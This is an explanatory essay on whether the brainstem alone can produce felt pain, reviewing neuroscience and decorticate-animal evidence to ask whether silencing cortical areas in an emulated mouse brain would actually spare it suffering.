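# Whether subcortical structures are enough for pain, and where an intervention in a brain emulation would have to act

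## Pain, nociception and the parts of the brain involved

In mammals, pain begins when nerve endings detect injury, and the brain then produces the experience of hurting. On the standard account, this experience arises in the cortex, the layered outer sheet of the cerebral hemispheres. Some neuroscientists think that structures beneath the cortex, especially the brainstem, can produce felt suffering by themselves. The disagreement matters for the care of laboratory animals and of children born without most of their cortex, and for brain emulation, the attempt to copy a particular brain into a computer cell by cell.

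A team running an emulated mouse brain might plan an experiment that will activate its injury signals. To keep the mouse from suffering, the team might first switch off the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, two areas of the cortex that studies of people link to the unpleasantness of pain. If the unpleasantness arises there, the plan should work. If the brainstem can produce it, the mouse will go on suffering, though the team may believe it has solved the problem. The mouse would perhaps suffer more than before, because the cortex normally helps to regulate the regions beneath it.

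Nobody can run this experiment yet, but the startup Eon Systems plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, according to The Decoder's *startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* (March 2026).

### Nociception, pain and distress

Nociception is the nervous system's detection and processing of harmful stimuli, whether or not the animal feels anything. Pain is the unpleasant experience that nociception usually causes. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) describes it as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with actual or potential tissue damage (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020, *The Revised IASP definition of pain*).

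Nociception can occur without pain. After a complete break in a person's spinal cord, the part below the break still processes signals from an injured foot, but those signals cannot reach the brain, so the person is unlikely to feel pain from them. *Mechanisms of Pain*, a 2009 National Academies chapter on laboratory animals, gives this example and clearly states the standard account.

Distress is any felt negative state, including pain, fear and breathlessness. An intervention could in principle remove an animal's pain but leave it terrified.

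Pain has an intensity, meaning how strong the sensation is, and an unpleasantness, meaning how much it bothers whoever feels it. The two can vary separately, so a treatment may make a pain less unpleasant without making it less intense.

In human studies, where people can report what they feel, activity in the somatosensory cortex best tracks the location and intensity of a stimulus. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and insula tracks the emotional side of pain, which is why the team in the example picks those two areas. However, this evidence is only a loose correlation. According to the National Academies chapter, activity in these regions cannot serve as a marker of pain, because conditions that are clearly not painful also produce it.

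### From a burnt paw to the brain

Heat on a mouse's hind paw first acts on nociceptors, the sensory neurons that respond to harmful stimuli. Each has one branch in the skin and another that enters the spinal cord. Proteins in the skin branch turn the heat into electrical impulses. One of these proteins, TRPV1, also responds to acid and to capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot. Nociceptors with thinly insulated fibres carry a fast, sharp signal, and those with uninsulated fibres carry a slower, more diffuse one.

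Nociceptors can keep signalling after the heat that caused a burn is gone. Damaged tissue releases chemicals that lower the threshold of nearby nociceptors and make normally silent ones responsive, so even a light touch may start to hurt. A team that wants to spare an emulated mouse pain therefore has to consider the hours after the burn as well as the burn itself.

Inside the spinal cord, nociceptors connect with neurons in the dorsal horn, the part of the cord's gray matter nearest the back. Some of these neurons pass the signal to nearby motor neurons, and the paw pulls away. This reflex doesn't need the brain. A surprisingly small number of other neurons send long fibres upward. Cameron, Polgár and colleagues (2015), in *The organisation of spinoparabrachial neurons in the mouse*, injected a tracer into the area around the parabrachial nucleus, a cell group in the pons, and the tracer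 travelled back along the fibres that end there. They estimated that in the outermost layer of one segment of the lower cord, about 240 of the roughly 4,500 neurons on one side, or about one in twenty, send fibres to this area. Nearly all the endings of such fibres were excitatory, meaning that they make the receiving cells more likely to fire.

Spinal projection neurons send fibres to the parabrachial nucleus, the thalamus, parts of the medulla, and the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that organises defensive behaviour (Ma, Dickie and colleagues, 2025, *Expression of Tacr1 and Gpr83 by spinal projection neurons*). An earlier study had reported that fibres from two genetically defined groups of these neurons miss the part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with the primary somatosensory cortex. Ma and colleagues traced fibres from both groups in mice and found that they do reach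 it. The route through the thalamus to the cortex probably helps an animal tell where an injury is and how severe it is.

The brainstem receives nociceptive signals directly from the spinal cord, so it does not depend on the cortex to relay them. In rats, Al-Khater and Todd (2009), in *Collateral projections of neurons in laminae I, III, and IV*, found that virtually every neuron in the cord's outermost layer that reaches the thalamus also sends a branch to the parabrachial area, which is in the brainstem. Between a third and a half also send one to the periaqueductal gray, another brainstem region.

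Signals from some injuries may reach the brain almost entirely by the brainstem route. The review *The Physiology of Bone Pain* describes work in which Williams and Ivanusic drilled into bone and looked for active neurons in the dorsal horn. They found activity in neurons that project to the parabrachial nucleus, but no evidence of it in neurons of the spinothalamic tract, the direct path to the thalamus. The negative result is only suggestive.

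From the parabrachial nucleus the signal can spread to the amygdala, the hypothalamus, the periaqueductal gray and the inner part of the thalamus. Researchers still disagree about the details. Torres-Rodriguez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *The parabrachial to central amygdala pathway is critical to injury-induced pain sensitization*, argue that the link to the amygdala is important, although some studies suggest that neurons from the spinal cord do not contact the parabrachial cells that form it. The role of the parabrachial nucleus itself is better supported. When Barik, Sathyamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *A spinoparabrachial circuit defined by Tacr1 expression drives pain*, activated some of the spinal neurons that send signals to it, uninjured mice behaved as if in pain.

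There is no single "suffering pathway" to cut. According to the National Academies chapter, which discusses the emotional side of pain in general, different aspects of the message probably travel by different routes.

### The signals that come back down

The brain also controls how much of the signal gets through. In the best-known pathway, the periaqueductal gray acts on a region of the medulla that sends fibres to the spinal cord. Almeida and Tavares (2026), in *Descending Pain Modulation Across Pain States*, stress that this control works in both directions. The medullary region contains "OFF-cells", which suppress nociception, and "ON-cells", which amplify it. The balance between them shifts with stress, inflammation and other demands on the animal. Suppression may help an animal escape a predator, for example, while amplification may help it protect a wound.

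The cortex influences this system but is not its only source of information. The periaqueductal gray receives fibres from the cortex, while the medullary region receives injury signals both directly from the dorsal horn and through the parabrachial nucleus. A loop from the spinal cord to the brainstem and back can therefore run when the cortex is inactive.

*Multiple Posterior Insula Projections to the Brainstem Descending Pain Modulatory System*, a 2024 tracing study in mice, reports dense fibres from the rear part of the insula throughout the parabrachial nucleus on the same side in all four animals examined. The study found no insular fibres in the middle or lower spinal cord, which suggests that this part of the insula acts on those levels indirectly. Silencing the insula therefore changes the input to the parabrachial nucleus, one of the main cell groups that receive the injury signal.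 Tracing cannot show whether this change would calm those cells or excite them. If the insula normally restrains them, silencing it would increase their activity (disinhibition) and could make any pain worse.

### What an emulation is, and what silencing means inside one

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from emulation, which matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. A simulated mouse might squeak when burnt because a programmer wrote a rule for squeaking, whereas an emulated mouse would squeak because its model nociceptors, dorsal horn and brainstem had done what a mouse's do. If a real mouse feels pain because of activity in its neurons, there is more reason to worry about pain in the emulation than in the simulation. Whether a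 computer can feel anything is disputed, but the question here is what would follow if it could.

Building an emulation means recording activity in living brains, mapping the wiring of a dead one slice by slice, and fitting a model to both. The resulting model can be simple. Eon Systems (2026) describes a fly model with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, built from the wiring, the strength of each connection (taken from the number of synapses), a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a basic firing rule. Each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The company reports 91% accuracy in behaviour but acknowledges that it could not trace the real motor neurons, because nobody had scanned the fly's body.

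Leaving out the spinal cord would matter for pain, because a copied mouse brain would then have no dorsal horn and the team would have to invent the signal that arrives from the paw. Chemical signalling is also a weak point, since Zanichelli and colleagues note that most brain models still leave out chemical modulation of the kind substance P provides. Cameron and colleagues found this signalling peptide in about 16% of the fibre endings they examined in the parabrachial area.

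Zanichelli and colleagues use "whole brain" for any model with at least 90% of the neurons in the original. A model of a mouse brain with 70 million neurons could therefore omit up to seven million, including the entire parabrachial nucleus, and still meet this definition.

The map of the mouse brain is far from complete. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, the largest densely mapped piece was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, and the next projects aimed to map 2–3% of the brain. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a full map of the male fruit fly's brain in September 2026, but it describes mapping only part of the mouse brain.

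Silencing means stopping chosen neurons from affecting others. In a living mouse, experimenters do this with drugs, light or genetic tools, which usually miss some of the chosen neurons or affect nearby ones. In an emulation, the team can edit the model to set the outgoing connections of every neuron in the insula to zero, change nothing else, and undo the edit later. Proposals for virtual painkillers rely on this precision.

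Silencing cortical neurons has wider effects even when the target is precise, because these neurons fire whether or not there is an injury. Every cell that receives signals from them also loses its normal background input.

### Losing the cortex and losing more than the cortex

Much of the older evidence comes from animals in which experimenters removed or disconnected part of the brain. A decorticate animal has lost the cortex but keeps the structures beneath it, including the thalamus. A decerebrate animal has lost everything above the brainstem, or above a specified cut through it. In the version the National Academies chapter describes, the cut usually passes through the midbrain, which disconnects the upper midbrain, including part of the periaqueductal gray, as well as the thalamus.

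Decerebrate animals still react to injury. In 1904 Woodworth and Sherrington described the pseudaffective reflex, an elaborate set of responses to a harmful stimulus that can include cries. Reflexes in these animals are stronger than normal because decerebration also removes descending control, which is mostly inhibitory.

The National Academies chapter states without qualification that these animals feel no pain, but its support for this is weaker than the wording implies. It cites veterinary guidelines on euthanasia, which hold that pain requires a working cortex as well as working subcortical structures. This restates the chapter's position and adds no measurements to support it. The chapter is more cautious about decorticate animals. It says that experiments on them must use general anaesthesia, because the neuroscientist Björn Merker and others have suggested that pain processing may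 sometimes occur in the thalamus.

### Four claims that sound alike

Arguments about the cortex and pain often slide between four claims:

- The cortex is necessary for pain in an intact adult.
- Subcortical structures are sufficient for pain in a brain that never had a cortex.
- Subcortical structures are sufficient for pain after an animal has lost its cortex.
- Subcortical structures produce only behaviour, and the animal feels nothing.

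Something is necessary for pain if pain cannot occur without it. Something is sufficient if pain can occur with it and without the part in dispute. (No brain region is sufficient in the strictest sense, since all of them need blood and oxygen.)

The claim about intact adults and the claim about brains that never had a cortex can both be true. In a brain that grows without a cortex, the lower parts may wire differently and take over some of the cortex's usual functions. *Scientists Grew More Human Brain Tissue in a Mouse Than Ever Before* (Cara, 2026) describes mice that lack much of the neocortex and hippocampus from birth but still function, with deficits in memory and other abilities. It attributes their ability to function to new connections formed early in development.

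Zheng, Turan and colleagues (2024) studied mice with a similar defect in *Life without Cortex*. The animals escaped from predators, hunted and learned their way through a labyrinth, though they took about three times as long as normal mice to master learning tasks. A follow-up, *Cognition Without Cortex* (Zheng, Turan and colleagues, 2025), found that they remembered a maze after gaps of weeks and even months. None of these tasks measures pain, and the mice kept some of their neocortex. As a useful comparison, the researchers in the 2024 study repeated some of the tests on mice whose brains had developed normally before recent damage to the cortex and hippocampus.

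If the emulated mouse's brain is a copy of a normal adult's, silencing its whole cortex resembles a sudden injury. The subcortical structures have not developed to take over the cortex's functions, and at first they have not had time to recover from its loss. Evidence from animals that never had a cortex, or that lost it months before a test, is therefore only indirectly relevant.

The claim that subcortical structures produce only behaviour is the hardest to test. Its defenders accept that a decorticate animal cries and escapes, but deny that this behaviour reveals any feeling. More observations of such behaviour will therefore not refute the claim, and the existence of reflexes does not confirm it.

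Pain that persists after the loss of one cortical area may still depend on the cortex. Suppose pain requires activity in the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex or the somatosensory cortex, and any one of them is enough. Silencing one area would then leave the other two to sustain pain, while silencing all three would abolish it. A patient who still feels pain without an insula therefore shows only that the insula is dispensable.

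Even if silencing an area stops pain, the pain may not arise there. Cutting the nerve from a burned paw also stops the pain, but nobody thinks the pain arises in the nerve.

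## Theories of where pain is felt

Both sides of the dispute over the cortex distinguish what pain depends on from where it arises. Neuroscientists who place feeling in the brainstem think the cortex supplies it with information, so losing an area of cortex may change what an animal feels but will not stop it feeling. Those who place feeling in the cortex think the brainstem keeps the cortex awake and passes signals to it. According to Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*, virtually all neuroscientists agree that consciousness in a healthy person depends on constant exchange between the cortex and the structures beneath it. They disagree about what those structures could do alone.

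### A proposal from epilepsy surgery

The brainstem position grew out of operations for severe epilepsy. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield removed large pieces of cortex from patients who were awake under local anaesthetic and could talk to him throughout. In 1954 he and his colleague Herbert Jasper reviewed 750 such operations. According to Merker's *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), they were impressed that patients stayed conscious even while the tissue was being removed, although they lost particular abilities or kinds of information.

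Penfield and Jasper also studied absence seizures, in which a person stares blankly for a few seconds and then carries on with no memory of the gap. The abnormal electrical activity starts in both hemispheres at once, which suggested to them that it came from a single source in the middle of the brain. While testing the cortex with electric current, they accidentally triggered every other kind of seizure, but never the full electrical pattern of an absence seizure. Stimulating the middle of the thalamus in cats did produce that pattern.

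They concluded that the brain completes its highest integration below the cortex, in a "centrencephalic system" that includes the core of the midbrain and parts of the thalamus. The evidence is only suggestive, because the operations always left some cortex in place, and that may have been enough for consciousness. The argument from seizures has also weakened. In a commentary published with Merker's article, the biological psychologist Anton Coenen points to later research that gives the cortex a prominent role in absence seizures.

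Penfield and Jasper thought their system normally worked by using the cortex. They never claimed it could work alone, so their theory does not imply that an animal without a cortex would feel anything. Merker went further and argued that such an animal could have feelings.

### Merker's model of the upper brainstem

Merker uses "consciousness" to mean any experience, however simple. An animal that feels a burn is conscious in this sense, even if it has no thoughts about the burn or about itself.

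Merker starts from a problem that every mobile animal faces. The animal needs food, shelter and safety, which are usually in different places, and it can do only one thing at a time. It therefore has to rank its needs, pick a target and choose a movement, and each choice affects the others. For example, a thirsty rat may do better to drink from the farther of two pools if it is already running that way. Merker calls this three-way dependence the "selection triangle" and argues that a brain works better if it makes all three choices together.

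This is difficult because the information comes in incompatible forms. The image in the eye shifts with every movement, information about posture comes from joints and muscles, and hunger has no direction. Merker proposes that the vertebrate brain solves the problem by simulating a body inside a world, centred on a point inside the head, and that the animal's needs bias what the animal does next. In his view, the body and world we experience are the simulated ones, and the needs appear in the simulation as feelings.

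He gives the example of breathing, which we normally don't notice. But when blood gases move too far from their normal levels, we feel acute panic, because we may have to clear an airway or climb out of a pit full of carbon dioxide. The feeling requires no sophisticated thought. Pain would fit the same pattern, since an injury also calls for immediate action.

Merker places the model at the top of the midbrain. All the brain's motor nerves start at or below this level, so anything the cortex contributes to behaviour has to pass through a narrow stretch of tissue there. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain's roof, contains stacked maps of visual, auditory and bodily space, and it also receives pain signals. The periaqueductal gray beneath it and the hypothalamus contribute motivation, while the substantia nigra contributes information about possible actions. All vertebrates have some version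 of these structures, which are older than the mammalian cortex. On Merker's account, the cortex later supplied them with much richer information about the world.

His claim is stronger than the title of his article suggests. He counts most of the thalamus as part of the cortical system, so in his view basic feeling could survive the loss of most of the thalamus as well as the cortex. But he includes in the upper brainstem the hypothalamus and the zona incerta, a region under the thalamus that he thinks may resolve competition between possible actions.

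Merker supports the theory with the purposeful behaviour of animals and children who lack a cortex, and with an experiment on cats that Sprague reported in 1966. A cat that loses the visual areas of one hemisphere stops responding to anything in the opposite half of its visual field. Damaging the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain then restores the cat's ability to turn towards moving objects, but not its ability to recognise patterns. The first injury had unbalanced the midbrain, and the second partly corrected this.

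An animal may therefore lose an ability after cortical damage because its brainstem has stopped working properly. So if the emulated mouse stops reacting to burns when the team silences its cortex, the team cannot conclude that the cortex was producing the pain.

The weakest step in Merker's theory is the inference from useful control to feeling. A model of the body and the world would help an animal choose its next action whether or not the animal felt anything. Ralf-Peter Behrendt, a psychiatrist, accepts that the upper brainstem has final control over behaviour but thinks it may work unconsciously. In his view, consciousness starts to matter when an animal has to delay or modify an impulse, and consciousness may require the thalamus and cortex.

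The psychologists Sam Doesburg and Lawrence Ward object that Merker's behavioural evidence would also support consciousness in box jellyfish, which hunt, mate and avoid obstacles. Merker sees no reason to credit these animals with experience. If they can do all this without consciousness, perhaps a child without a cortex can smile and cry without it. Merker can answer that jellyfish lack the right architecture, but his case then rests on that architecture, and he needs an independent reason to think it produces feeling.

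Daniel Collerton and Elaine Perry object that damage to the superior colliculus usually impairs orienting but leaves consciousness intact. Merker anticipates this objection in his article, comparing the brain to a well-organised army that can keep functioning after it loses its commander. He may be right, but if so, it is harder to test his theory by damaging the structures he names.

### The argument from pain

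Marshall Devor, a pain researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *Pain, cortex, and consciousness* (2007) by comparing pain with the other senses. Applying a current to the right area of cortex readily evokes sensations of vision, hearing, smell or touch, and damage to that area impairs the sense. Devor argues that pain is different, because stimulating the cortex rarely hurts, seizures that spread through it are rarely painful, and cortical injuries do not abolish pain.

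Someone who thinks pain is felt in the cortex might reply that pain needs a precise pattern of activity across many areas, which a crude electrode cannot produce. Devor answers that such a fragile pattern should be easy to disrupt, so damage to any one of the areas should stop pain. This works well against that reply, but it doesn't rule out that any one of several areas is enough for pain. Anyone who proposes this would still have to explain why a crude current can make people see or hear things but rarely causes pain.

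Baron and Devor (2022), in *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem*, turned these observations into a general theory. They argue that pain is perhaps the clearest example of conscious experience, so if pain arises below the cortex, consciousness can too. They conjecture that the cortex expanded during evolution because it could do heavy computation for an existing generator of consciousness, which they tentatively place in the brainstem. A related paper, *Searching in the wrong place*, rightly calls this generator "still-enigmatic", because the theory proposes where it is but not how it works.

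There is also an evolutionary reason to think that pain needs little help from the cortex. Recognising a face takes a great deal of processing, but the message from an injury is simply to fight or flee. Baron, Minert and Devor (2025), in *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience*, point out that this message is already available at the first connection in the central nervous system, and they propose that raw consciousness began with pain. For a burnt paw, however, the first connection is in the spinal cord, which few people think feels pain, so the argument does not show where pain is felt.

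Devor and colleagues published a new statement of the theory, *Brainstem Theory of Consciousness*, in *The Neuroscientist* in August 2026, according to the medical education site Omnicuris. *When does consciousness arise*, a review from April 2026, also argues for a subcortical basis for consciousness. It suggests that a primitive form of feeling may emerge in the third trimester of pregnancy, well before the cortex matures.

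### A brainstem site that puts rats under

Devor's laboratory has also found a place in the brainstem where a minute amount of anaesthetic makes a rat lose consciousness. *From molecule to oblivion* (Baron and Devor, 2023) reviews this work. The researchers injected pentobarbital, a barbiturate, at points on a grid covering the whole brain. The rats lost consciousness only when the drug was injected into one small paired area near the border between the midbrain and the pons, which the researchers named the mesopontine tegmental anesthesia area (MPTA).

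Injections into the site made rats limp and unresponsive to painful stimuli, and their brain waves became similar to those of sleep. An injection of ten billionths of a litre, enough to reach at most about 1,900 neurons, had an anaesthetic effect. Injections that missed the site by less than a millimetre had none. The effect began within a minute or two, too quickly for the drug to have spread to the cortex, and the same dose injected into a vein did not work. Other laboratories have reproduced the result with barbiturates, though one could not reproduce it with propofol, another anaesthetic.

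Baron and Devor reject the idea that consciousness arises at this site. When the researchers destroyed the MPTA, the rats did not fall into a coma. They slept less than normal and needed nearly lethal doses of pentobarbital or propofol to be anaesthetised. Silencing the site with a local anaesthetic did not make rats unconscious either.

The drug probably works by disinhibition. It quiets cells in the MPTA that normally inhibit neighbouring cells, which then fire and suppress activity elsewhere, including in the cortex. To test this, the researchers gave the neighbouring cells an artificial receptor that responds to a different drug, one that is otherwise largely inert. Exciting the cells this way had an anaesthetic effect, while inhibiting them had no obvious effect.

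These results fit the standard cortical reply that the brainstem switches the cortex on and off, while experience arises in the cortex. Coenen holds that the midbrain is enough for being awake, but that experience also requires the thalamus and cortex. In Baron and Devor's own model, the MPTA suppresses the cortex, as this reply requires.

However, in their model the MPTA also inhibits arousal centres in the brainstem. If the brainstem generates experience, the drug may be stopping it there. The experiments therefore support neither side. Small brainstem injuries can put people in a coma, but this doesn't support either side, because it would happen whether the brainstem generates experience or only enables other parts of the brain to generate it.

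The rats' lack of response to painful stimuli is even weaker evidence of where pain arises. Some MPTA cells send fibres down to the medulla and spinal cord, where they block injury signals on their way to the brain. The rats' brain waves also alternated between a deep-sleep pattern and one like that of waking or dreaming, which leaves some doubt about whether they were unconscious the whole time.

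Matthias Michel, a philosopher who defends the cortical view, might reconsider if a person who had lost the sensation of pain through damage to the cortex regained it while researchers stimulated subcortical structures. He told Scientific American that he "would be blown away" by such a result.

### Pain as an exchange between thalamus and cortex

The cortical position has far more supporters. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes the brainstem hypothesis as a "distinctly minority view" in research on human consciousness, but adds that current evidence does not definitively exclude it. Akbari, van Erp and Fisher (2024), in *Consciousness, Cortex, and Neuropsychoanalysis*, summarise the usual view that the brainstem regulates arousal and that awareness is mainly a function of the cortex.

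On this view, pain arises when the thalamus passes an injury signal to the cortex and the two keep exchanging signals, so a signal that has reached only the brainstem or thalamus is not yet pain. Sgourdou (2022), in *The Consciousness of Pain*, defends an account of this kind. She compares the areas that process pain with the areas whose activity disappears under deep anaesthesia, and finds that they overlap in the thalamus and cortex. This overlap is weak evidence about where pain arises, because anaesthetics also act on the brainstem.

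Stronger evidence comes from vision. Signals from the eye pass through subcortical structures to the primary visual cortex and then sweep rapidly across higher areas. This first sweep appears to be unconscious. People report seeing something only later, when signals start to travel back and forth within the cortex.

Two well-known theories build on findings like these. Recurrent-processing theory identifies experience with the feedback. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, making it available for memory, planning and speech. *Neurophysiological mechanisms of implicit and explicit memory in the process of consciousness* notes that recent accounts usually place both the feedback and the workspace in networks of the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex.

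If these theories are right about the location, a brainstem alone would feel nothing. It could detect a burn, raise the heart rate and make the animal flee, but it would lack cortical feedback and a cortical workspace to receive the signal.

The theories are less decisive if feedback or broadcasting matters wherever it happens. The superior colliculus and the periaqueductal gray also send signals back and forth, and Merker's model gathers information from many sources for a single decision. David Edelman, a neuroscientist who considers the loops between thalamus and cortex central to consciousness in mammals, allows that other richly interconnected structures could in theory serve the same function. Michel, by contrast, accepts consciousness in birds, whose pallium works much like a cortex, but thinks that even the experience of a dim light "would require something like the cortex".

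Blindsight is the best direct evidence that the midbrain can process information without experience. Some people with damage to the visual cortex respond to objects they insist they cannot see. Doesburg and Ward note that researchers have traced this ability partly to the superior colliculus, which is central to Merker's model. These people are otherwise fully conscious, but they are not aware of what their midbrain detects.

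The neuropsychologist Mark Solms objects to starting with vision because vision can be unconscious, whereas feelings are conscious by nature. This is plausible as a point about what the word "feeling" means, but it cannot settle whether an animal without a cortex has feelings, because nociception can also make an animal cry and flee.

Doesburg and Ward also argue that the midbrain's representations are too coarse to account for the colours and shapes we see. This objection is stronger for vision than for pain, because a burn could be agonising even if the animal could only roughly locate it.

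### Raw feeling and explicit pain

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as pain. Merker borrows a scale of sentience from Indian tradition. Its first stage is "This," its second is "This is so," and its third is "I am affected by this which is so." He counts every stage as conscious. Someone who reserves the word "pain" for the third stage could agree with him that a brainstem has experiences but deny that it has pain.

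Derbyshire (2016) takes a similar position in *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain*. He was responding to *Why fish do not feel pain* (Key, 2016), which argued that fish lack the brain structures needed for pain. Derbyshire allows that subcortical circuits might support an immediate, raw experience. He argues that the need for a cortex becomes obvious only when we think of pain as something an individual explicitly knows it is feeling.

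Derbyshire's view would reassure a laboratory only if the raw state were neutral, or if suffering also required explicit knowledge. The usual reason for preventing pain is that it feels bad, and a raw state might feel bad without the animal knowing anything about it. A person in agony often can't reflect on the pain either.

Adam Shriver states a related view in the title of his reply to Key, *Cortex necessary for pain — but not in sense that matters* (2016). One could develop such a view by distinguishing the intensity of pain from its unpleasantness. Suppose the cortex represents where an injury is and how strong the sensation is, while subcortical structures make the sensation unpleasant. An animal without a cortex would then lack pain in the full human sense, but it could still suffer. However, human studies link unpleasantness to cortical areas too, so a defender of this view has to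 argue that those areas only regulate or register unpleasantness that arises in subcortical structures.

### A brain that grew around its cortex

Doesburg and Ward think that the midbrain and the thalamocortical system probably both play crucial roles. They write that the midbrain could be enough for a crude form of consciousness, but that the cortex and thalamus might "take over" in normal adults. Edelman adds that the deeper structures might develop further than usual when the cortex fails to form, though he stresses that nobody has verified this.

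Together, these suggestions form a mixed position in which the brainstem may be able to sustain feeling in a brain that developed without a cortex, but not in one that developed with a cortex and then lost it. A normal midbrain develops with constant input from the cortex. In cats, for instance, about 17 visual areas of the cortex send fibres to the superior colliculus. Losing all this input at once could leave the midbrain unable to do what it might have done if it had developed without a cortex.

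Merker sees no need to assume that children without a cortex have unusually wired brains. He notes that animals also behave purposefully after losing the cortex in adulthood, although the rats he describes had time to recover first. He accepts that massive damage to both hemispheres typically leaves human adults in a persistent vegetative state, awake but showing no sign of awareness. He attributes this partly to the disruption of brainstem mechanisms that normally receive signals from the cortex.

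Merker's theory and the mixed position may therefore agree that an adult mouse might feel little or nothing just after the team silences its cortex. They differ over whether feeling would return once the brainstem had adjusted. In an emulation, its return would depend partly on whether the model allows connections to change.

### What each position predicts

The predictions below assume that the emulation copies a normal adult brain, that such a copy can feel pain, and that the thalamus keeps running. "Cortical pain areas" means the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula.

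| Position | (a) Only the cortical pain areas silenced | (b) The whole cortex silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem generates feeling (Merker; Baron and Devor) | Suffering continues. It may get better or worse as signals from the cortex to the brainstem change. | Suffering can continue in a simpler form, although the sudden loss of input may disrupt the brainstem for a time. |
| Pain arises from exchange between thalamus and cortex (Sgourdou) | Pain stops only if the exchange depends on these areas. | Pain stops. Reflexes and escape may continue. |
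| Recurrent processing within the cortex | Pain may continue if feedback in other areas, such as the somatosensory cortex, can sustain it. | Pain stops. |
| Global workspace in the cortex | Pain may continue if the injury signal reaches the workspace by another route. | Pain stops. |
| Raw state possible, but pain requires explicit knowledge (Derbyshire) | Explicit pain may weaken or stop. A raw state may remain. | Explicit pain stops. A raw state may remain. |
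| Cortex necessary for pain, but not in the sense that matters (Shriver) | What matters morally may remain. | Pain in the full sense stops. What matters morally may remain. |
| Mixed: the brainstem is enough only in a brain that developed without a cortex | Pain may continue if the remaining cortex can sustain it. | Pain stops, at least at first. |

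## Animals with the cortex or forebrain removed

Experimenters have removed the cortex from animals since the nineteenth century, and some have cut away or disconnected nearly everything above the spinal cord. The table orders these animals by how much of the brain remains. It covers only behaviour, because the animals cannot report what they feel.

| What the animal keeps | What it still does when hurt | What it has lost, compared with the row above |
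|---|---|---|
| Everything except the cortex | Escapes, attacks, and learns to avoid the source of the harm | Some complex defences, such as burying the source (compared with an intact animal) |
| The thalamus, hypothalamus and brainstem | Shows organised rage and flight | The ability to feed itself |
| The brainstem, or most of it | Turns to the injury, cries, bites and flees while the stimulus lasts | Cries that outlast the stimulus |
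| The medulla and spinal cord | Cries during a shock | Coordinated attack and escape |
| The spinal cord | Pulls the limb away | All cries |

### Without the cortex

In 1892 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz described a dog that lived for 18 months after he had removed most of its cerebral hemispheres. The dog walked well, even on rough ground. If someone pinched it, it turned and snapped, though its aim was poor. It ate meat soaked in milk but refused meat soaked in bitter quinine. When it hurt a hind leg, it held the leg up and trotted on the other three. Goltz had also removed much of the basal ganglia, cell groups under the cortex that help to select movements, so the dog had less brain than a decorticate animal normally has.

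The dog's response to its injured leg is the most interesting of these observations because it lasted much longer than a response to a pinch. But an injured leg keeps sending signals, so this may have been only a reflex response to a continuing stimulus.

Most later studies used rats. The neuroscientist Ian Whishaw reviewed them in 1990, and the philosopher Derek Shiller discusses his review in *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* Rats without a cortex can navigate by landmarks, solve simple problems and learn to avoid things that hurt them. They have poor control of their tongue and jaws, use their forepaws more when swimming, care badly for their young and stop hoarding food. Shiller is wary of the studies because these losses are much milder than he expected and because neuroscientists now rarely discuss the studies, but he has never seen anyone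 challenge them.

Kolb and Whishaw (1981) did the only study of nociception in decorticate rats that Shiller found in the review. An intact rat that gets a shock from an object in its cage typically avoids the object and sprays bedding over it. The decorticate rats quickly learned to avoid the source of the shocks but did not bury it. Whishaw suggests they may have been too clumsy to do so.

Research on play supports his caution. *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats* reports that young decorticate rats attacked their partners as often as intact rats did, and were just as likely to defend themselves. One rat pinned the other only half as often, but this was because they used an adult style of defence that rarely leads to a pin, not because they were less playful. Likewise, a decorticate rat that doesn't bury the source of a shock may still mind the shock as much as any other rat.

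Kolb and Whishaw also compared rats that had lost the cortex in infancy with rats that had lost it as adults, and found similar behavioural deficits in both groups. This is a problem for the mixed position, the view that a brainstem can sustain feeling only if it developed without a cortex. If early rewiring gave the brainstem important new abilities, the rats operated on in infancy should have done much better. Its supporters can reply that rewiring might affect feeling without affecting these behaviours, but they would then need other evidence that it does.

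Decortication also causes losses outside the cortex. Shiller puts the total loss at about 40% of the rat's brain, including later shrinkage in the remaining regions. Much of this shrinkage is in the thalamus, where many cells die after losing their targets in the cortex. Long-surviving decorticate rats therefore also live without most of the thalamus, whereas silencing an emulated cortex would leave the thalamus intact.

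Damage to the anterior cingulate cortex alone can reduce rats' efforts to escape from painful stimuli, even though rats with no cortex still learn to avoid shocks. To explain this, Shiller borrows an idea from Merker's discussion of Sprague's cats, in which a second injury partly reversed the effects of the first. He suggests that losing one area may disinhibit the frontal cortex, which then overrides the midbrain's responses. Removing the whole cortex would end this override. This is speculative, but if he is right, an emulated mouse might react less to a burn after the team silences one cortical area, even though its midbrain is responding as strongly as before.

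### Rage in cats

In the 1920s, physiologists at Harvard found that cats without a cortex could respond to a light touch with rage, hissing, arching their backs and lashing out. Philip Bard then removed progressively more of the brain to find out what the rage depended on. In 1928 he reported that the rage persisted after he removed the cortex, the basal ganglia and the front half of the region containing the thalamus and hypothalamus. When he also removed the back of the hypothalamus, only fragments of the behaviour remained.

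The low threshold for rage suggests that the cortex, or something else in the forebrain, had been inhibiting the hypothalamus and midbrain. This somewhat supports the worry that silencing the cortex could make distress worse.

The effect depends on which parts of the forebrain the animal loses. In 1948 Bard and Vernon Mountcastle reported that cats became unusually placid after losing only the neocortex, the newer and larger part of the cortex. The cats became savage when the researchers also removed older parts of the forebrain, such as the amygdala. So "without a cortex" can describe an animal that is very hard to provoke or one that attacks when touched. A team planning to silence an emulated cortex would have to specify which cells to silence.

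The Harvard researchers called this behaviour "sham rage", and Woodworth and Sherrington called the reactions of decerebrate animals "pseudaffective". Both terms imply that the animal feels nothing, an assumption neither group had a way to test.

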